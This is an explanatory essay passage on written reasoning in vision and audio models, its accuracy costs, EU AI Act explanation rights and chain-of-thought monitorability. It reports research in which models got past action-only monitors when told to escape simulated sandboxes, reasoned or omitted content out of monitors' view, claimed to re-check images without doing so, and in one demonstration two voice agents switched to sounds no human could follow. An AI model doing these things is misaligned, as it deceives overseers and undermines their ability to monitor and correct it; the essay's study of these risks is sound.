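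When the model's final answer differed from the one its reasoning pointed to, the final answer was right much more often. The model was evidently using something besides its written conclusion, possibly the image. Li and colleagues tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the improvement on maths between the two sizes suggests that larger models may gain more from writing.

### Reasoning about sound

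Audio models have had a similar problem. The *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) says that earlier models usually did better with little or no reasoning, and attributes this to "textual surrogate reasoning". When asked why a song is sad, a model would cite sad lyrics instead of a minor key. Its developers had taught it to reason using examples from text models, which had no audio to reason about.

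To change this, StepFun's developers chose questions that require listening to pitch, rhythm or timbre. The model wrote several chains of reasoning for each question, and the developers kept those that mentioned the sound, made sense and reached the right answer. They trained the model on these and repeated the process.

| Test | Step-Audio 2 (previous model) | Step-Audio-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio (spoken logic problems) | 59.1% | 98.7% |
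| MMSU (understanding of speech) | 64.3% | 75.9% |
| Wild Speech (conversation) | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| MMAU (general audio understanding) | 78.0% | 77.7% |

The biggest gain came on logic problems, which a model could solve from a transcript. Scores on MMAU did not improve. These results show that reasoning training can help an audio model, but they are weak evidence that reasoning about the sound itself helps.

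The developers also gave the model 20% of the reward for writing any reasoning at all. Without that bonus, the model's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500 during training, but its MMAU score was only 1.2 points lower than with it. A fairer test of the method would compare the finished model's answers with and without reasoning on questions that a transcript can't answer.

### Ways to keep the image in use

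The simplest remedy is to show the image again. Sun and colleagues trained models on examples in which a compressed copy of the image reappears halfway through the reasoning. This puts image tokens close to the text the model is writing. Their system beat the previous best by an average of 3.4 points on five maths benchmarks, although some of that gain may come from the new reasoning examples in its training data.

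A system can also zoom in by adding an enlarged part of the picture, which may recover detail the encoder missed the first time, but only if the system picks the right part. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that a model's deeper layers often attend to the relevant region even when its answer is wrong. Highlighting that region improved accuracy in four model families without any training.

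*A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes claim to re-examine an image, with phrases like "let me look again", without doing so. *ReGround* (2026) found that a second look helps more when the model has correctly identified what went wrong. In *Look on Demand* (2026), the reasoning model can request evidence from a separate vision model when needed, but the reply is text, so it has the same limits as a caption.

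Another approach is to reason in pictures. Xie and Alanwar describe *Visual Planning*, in which a model plans by generating a sequence of images. It does better on spatial tasks than models that plan in text. A drawing can record an exact position that a phrase like "slightly to the left" would lose. But a mistake in one drawing can carry into the next, as it did when models took turns captioning and drawing.

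A model can also do its intermediate steps in internal vectors instead of words. In a system called Coconut, a language model feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word. This can keep several possible next steps open, where a word would commit the model to one. The Coconut experiments tested reasoning in language models, so they don't show that vectors preserve visual detail better than words. Vectors are also much harder for people to check.

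Developers can instead keep the written reasoning and reward accurate perception. *Vision-SR1* rewarded complete descriptions, which modestly raised scores. *Remember-R1* (2026) rewards a model for continuing to use visual evidence as it reasons, which addresses the neglect more directly than rewarding the first description. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives this idea some support, finding that models that attended to the image mainly when giving the answer, and less while reasoning, tended to gain less from chain-of-thought. This is only a correlation, and stronger models may simply be better both at attending to the image while reasoning and at using chain-of-thought.

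For many questions, it may be better not to write. In *Think or Not?* (2025), a small model answered 52.1% of phone-screen tasks correctly with or without reasoning, and another 14.5% correctly only without it. Li and colleagues also trained models to decide whether to reason. The 7B model learned to reason on maths and scored 64.7% on MathVista, as good as the version that always reasoned. The 2B model learned to answer maths questions directly. But each model made one choice for a whole type of task, so it couldn't yet pick out the individual questions on which writing would help.

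## What follows for requiring models to write out their reasoning

A developer who cared only about accuracy could let a model reason in words about maths and answer directly when it compares faces. But many people also want written reasoning so they can check what a model is doing. Whether a rule should require it depends on how much the text helps them check the model and how much accuracy is lost by requiring it.

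### Three requirements that people run together

Someone who wants an AI system to "show its reasoning" may be asking for any of these:

- **Reasoning before answering:** the model writes out chain-of-thought and then gives its answer.
- **Explaining afterwards:** the model, or the organisation that uses it, gives reasons for an answer that already exists.
- **Keeping a readable record:** the organisation stores what the system received, what it did and what it answered, so that someone can examine the case later.

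Written reasoning can change an answer only if it comes before the answer. An explanation written afterward could still affect the next answer if it stays in the model's input, much as explaining one choice can influence how a person makes the next. A system that handles many cases can avoid this by starting each case with a new context.

A rule could therefore require explanations and records from a face-matching system without making it any less accurate.

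### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations make using the output of a high-risk AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

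Article 86 does not require a model to reason in words before it answers. If police arrested a man after a system matched his face to security footage, they could explain that the system compared his photograph with a still from the footage and ranked him as the closest match, and that an officer checked the result before the arrest. They could give this explanation even if the system had written out no reasoning. A court might decide that a "meaningful" explanation has to include why the system preferred this man's face, but the police could still produce that explanation after the system had answered. Article 86 also allows national law to restrict the right to an explanation in some cases.

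It is less clear when the right takes effect. The law firm Cooley explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the sections that classify Annex III systems as high-risk and regulate them apply only from 2 December 2027. The amended text does not postpone Article 86, which is in another chapter. Another law firm, Steptoe, notes that the amendments did not change the dates of other obligations.

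So the right formally applies already, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply for another year. Someone seeking an explanation now could argue that a system only needs to be on the Annex III list, while the organisation could reply that no listed system counts as high-risk yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the organisation some support, because it dates the rules for Annex III systems to December 2027 and mentions no exception for explanations.

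The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, which is a duty to keep records. That duty is among the postponed sections.

### Why safety researchers want to read the reasoning

The main argument for reasoning before answering comes from AI safety. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that models which "think" in human language give people an unusual opportunity to look for signs of intent to misbehave. An agent that deletes a file might be tidying up or hiding a failed test, and its reasoning may reveal which. *Monitorability* is the extent to which a reader can tell what a model is doing, and why, from its written reasoning. Korbak and his co-authors, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accept that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and recommend using it alongside other safety methods.

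One reason to expect the text to be informative is that a model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many steps in a row before it has to write something down. In a longer calculation, some intermediate results have to pass through the text, where a reader may be able to see them. If the model can do the whole calculation within its layers, it doesn't have to write any of it down.

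In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI researchers tested how well one model could detect problems by reading another's reasoning. They scored each monitor by multiplying the share of problem cases it flagged by the share of harmless cases it cleared. A monitor that flags 80% of problem cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The researchers found that leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

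That result is less encouraging for perceptual tasks, where models often write little, as GPT-4o did in its published failure on the face-matching test. Requiring written reasoning on these tasks would produce the kind of short texts that tend to be least informative to a monitor.

### Monitoring is getting harder

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

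Models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), reports AISI's figures for maths problems that models solved without any written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models tested only solved problems that would take the student at most about 6 minutes. A reader therefore can't assume that a model must write out reasoning of that difficulty. The figure may not apply to other work, such as planning a long series of actions.

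*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in September that safety researchers thought Astra reasons less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

OpenAI's own researchers expect the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, as do models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through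 their reasoning. If they are right, monitorability will fall as models improve, even if nobody tries to hide anything.

An earlier OpenAI study was more reassuring. It found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, and that further training after the initial stage made them worse at it. The later study found that some kinds of training can improve this control. AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly told the models to leave things out, so the result doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

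Monitoring only a model's actions can't fully replace reading its reasoning. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that was given only their actions more often than earlier models did. The monitor still caught nearly every attempt that required the most complicated steps. These results strengthen the case for reading models' reasoning while it remains readable, and for developing methods that don't depend on it.

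### Does the text reflect what produced the answer?

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. It is unfaithful if it omits something that mattered or cites something that did not. One test is to change the input. If a model switches its answer to C after someone adds the hint "I think it's C", faithful reasoning should mention the hint. *Monitoring Monitorability* includes tests that change the input in this way, and others that check whether a monitor can identify the process a model used or a property of the result.

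The studies of perception and pattern-finding contain several signs of unfaithful reasoning. Models sometimes reached the right answer after stating a wrong rule or arguing for a different answer, and some claimed to look at an image again without doing so.

In other cases the text clearly did influence the answer. For example, GPT-4o wrote a false rule about length and rejected a valid string of letters because of it. Its reasoning was wrong about the grammar, but it probably does explain how the model made the mistake.

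Written reasoning is most useful to a monitor when the model's answer depends on it, but that is also when a bad description can do the most damage. If the answer didn't depend on the text, a misleading description couldn't lower accuracy, but the text would also reveal little about how the model reached its answer. Models lose accuracy on faces when they write out their reasoning, which suggests that the writing affects their answers. The content of the writing may not be the cause, since irrelevant text can lower accuracy too.

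### The case against a blanket rule

The most direct objection to requiring written reasoning is that it can reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that chain-of-thought lowered accuracy in every vision-language model they tested on faces, and the later studies of spatial judgment and fine-grained classification found the same effect in many smaller models. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which chain-of-thought made harmful outputs more frequent, so requiring it won't necessarily make a model safer.

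Another objection is that explanations can persuade people without informing them. For example, "the ears and hairline match" doesn't help a reviewer choose a candidate if the other candidates' ears and hairlines match too, but it still sounds like a reason. When Qwen3-8B judged answers shown with their reasoning, it accepted nearly all of them, right or wrong. People may be harder to persuade than a small model, but anyone writing a rule that relies on human reviewers should test that first.

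The same problem can affect safety monitoring. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's written reasoning looks harmless and the monitor has little other evidence.

A rule could also make the reasoning less trustworthy. If regulators graded the text, developers would have a motive to train models to write whatever gets good grades. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses this risk for *process supervision*, which rewards the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Its issue brief leaves open whether developers should use process supervision even if it makes models harder to monitor. Some remedies for neglecting an image, such as rewarding complete descriptions, also train the text directly. These remedies may make the text more informative about the image,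 but developers should check that they don't also train the model to write what readers like to see.

Xie and Alanwar argue that models should not reason in language at all. They think language belongs at a model's boundary, not in its internal representation, and they accept that this would make it harder for people to audit what a model does. They also see no reason for two AI agents to keep talking to each other in human language. They describe a 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents discovered that both were AI and switched from English to sounds that no human listener could follow. Models that reason in pictures or internal vectors might avoid some of the loss caused by putting things into words, but a rule requiring written reasoning would exclude them.

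### How much would reviewers have to catch?

Written reasoning might make up for the errors it causes if reviewers could use it to find mistakes. The 2024 face-matching scores can be used to estimate how good reviewers would have to be at this. The estimate is only an illustration, since nobody has tested reviewers on these answers and the models are old.

Let *E*₁ be the number of errors with direct answering and *E*₂ the larger number with chain-of-thought. Suppose that nobody reviews the direct answers, and that reviewers catch and correct a share *r* of the errors made with reasoning. The two methods are equally accurate when *E*₂(1 − *r*) = *E*₁, which gives

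*r* = (*E*₂ − *E*₁) / *E*₂

| Model | Errors per 1,000, direct | Errors per 1,000, with reasoning | Extra errors | Share reviewers must correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 560 | 704 | 144 | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 340 | 454 | 114 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 360 | 488 | 128 | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 | 52 | 30 | 58% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost the least accuracy, but its reviewers would have to catch the largest share of errors, because that share depends on the ratio between the two error counts. The test had only 500 problems, so chance alone could put the true share anywhere from about 15% to 79%.

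These shares assume that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. If they wrongly overturned 5% of correct answers, GPT-4o's reviewers would need to correct 31% of the errors instead of 26%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reviewers would introduce 47 new errors while checking its 948 correct answers, more than twice as many as the model makes when it answers directly. Even if they corrected all 52 of its mistakes, reasoning plus review would still do worse than direct answering.

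The assumption that nobody reviews direct answers also favours written reasoning. If reviewers could correct 20% of the errors in direct answers, they would need to correct 41% of GPT-4o's errors with reasoning, and 66% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, for written reasoning to be as accurate. Reviewers probably could correct some errors in direct answers, because a reviewer with the photographs can compare the faces without reading anything. A reviewer with only the text will struggle to find errors, since the candidates in this test shared the seven attributes a description would most likely mention.

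### When a small loss is worth paying

Supporters of written reasoning can reply that they want to prevent worse things than mistaken matches. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. On this view, being able to check a system is worth a slight loss of accuracy.

The strength of the reply depends on how much harm the system could do. Suppose a model takes a seriously harmful action once in 10,000 tasks, and reading its reasoning raises the chance of stopping that action by 30 percentage points. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate, reasoning would add 300 errors over those tasks and prevent 0.3 harmful actions on average. The rule would be worthwhile if a harmful action were at least 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary error, which is plausible for an agent that can change a power station's software but implausible for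 a program that can only sort photographs.

Requiring written reasoning may not make many agents less accurate. They plan, calculate and write code, and written reasoning usually improves performance on tasks with steps that a model can state. It reduces accuracy mainly on perceptual judgments, which often give a model less opportunity to do serious harm on its own. Much of the accuracy lost under a blanket rule would therefore be on tasks where monitoring is least useful for catching serious harm. Perceptual errors can still be serious, for example if police arrest someone because of a wrong match, but the remedy then is more accurate matching and a careful human check.

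Another option, suggested by *Monitoring Monitorability*, is to replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be equally capable and easier to monitor, but this uses more computing power. It might not work for perception, because longer reasoning often makes vision-language models less accurate at perceptual tasks.

### Designs that keep some of both

Developers have several alternatives to requiring chain-of-thought everywhere.

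| Design | What it preserves | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, explain afterwards | The direct answer, plus reasons that people can question | On CV-Bench, a small model trained this way scored about halfway between reasoning first and direct answering |
| Run both modes and flag disagreements | The direct answer, plus a warning about doubtful cases | The accuracy of each mode separately, but not how well reviewers resolve the disagreements |
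| Require reasoning only where tests show that it helps | Accuracy on perceptual tasks and readable reasoning on the rest | A 7B model that learned when to reason matched one that always reasoned on MathVista |
| Keep the image evidence in the record | The means to check an answer against the original picture | Highlighting the relevant region can improve a model's answers, but its value to later reviewers is unknown |

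**Answering first** prevents the explanation from affecting an already trained model's answer, as long as the system doesn't let the model revise that answer. The loss in the table arose because Li and colleagues had also trained the model to write explanations. However, the explanation may be plausible but unrelated to how the model chose its answer. It could satisfy an organisation's duty to explain how it reached a decision, but a safety monitor should give it little weight.

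Running a model both with and without written reasoning, then having reviewers check the cases where the answers differ, works best when the model is accurate. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two modes made mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 73 of 1,000 faces, including nearly all of the 22 that direct answering got wrong. On the same assumption, GPT-4o's modes would disagree on about 630, too many for reviewers to check. In practice, both modes probably fail on some of the same difficult faces, so there would be fewer disagreements and reviewers would miss some shared mistakes. The written reasoning also comes from a separate run, so it can't show how the model reached its direct answer.

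Developers who test before requiring written reasoning need to test each model on each task, because chain-of-thought can hurt one model and not another on the same problems. Liu and colleagues have released their six tasks for developers to use, and suggest looking for warning signs from psychology, such as material that is hard to put into words. They don't claim that these signs can reliably classify new tasks. The tests also have to be large. A developer needs about 600 problems in each mode, with and without chain-of-thought, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 97.8% to 94.8%.

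Keeping the image doesn't affect the answer, and it lets a reviewer notice details that no description mentions. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes auditing a model before release, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Stored images help mainly with investigations, and they reveal nothing about a model's intentions. Storing images of faces also creates a privacy risk, so organisations need limits on who can see them and for how long.

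Developers can combine these designs. An agent could write out its plan, send each face comparison to a model that answers directly, and store the photographs with the result. The monitor could read the plan, where misconduct is most likely to show, and a reviewer could check the match by eye. The agent would have to send only the photographs, without any description of the suspect it had already written.
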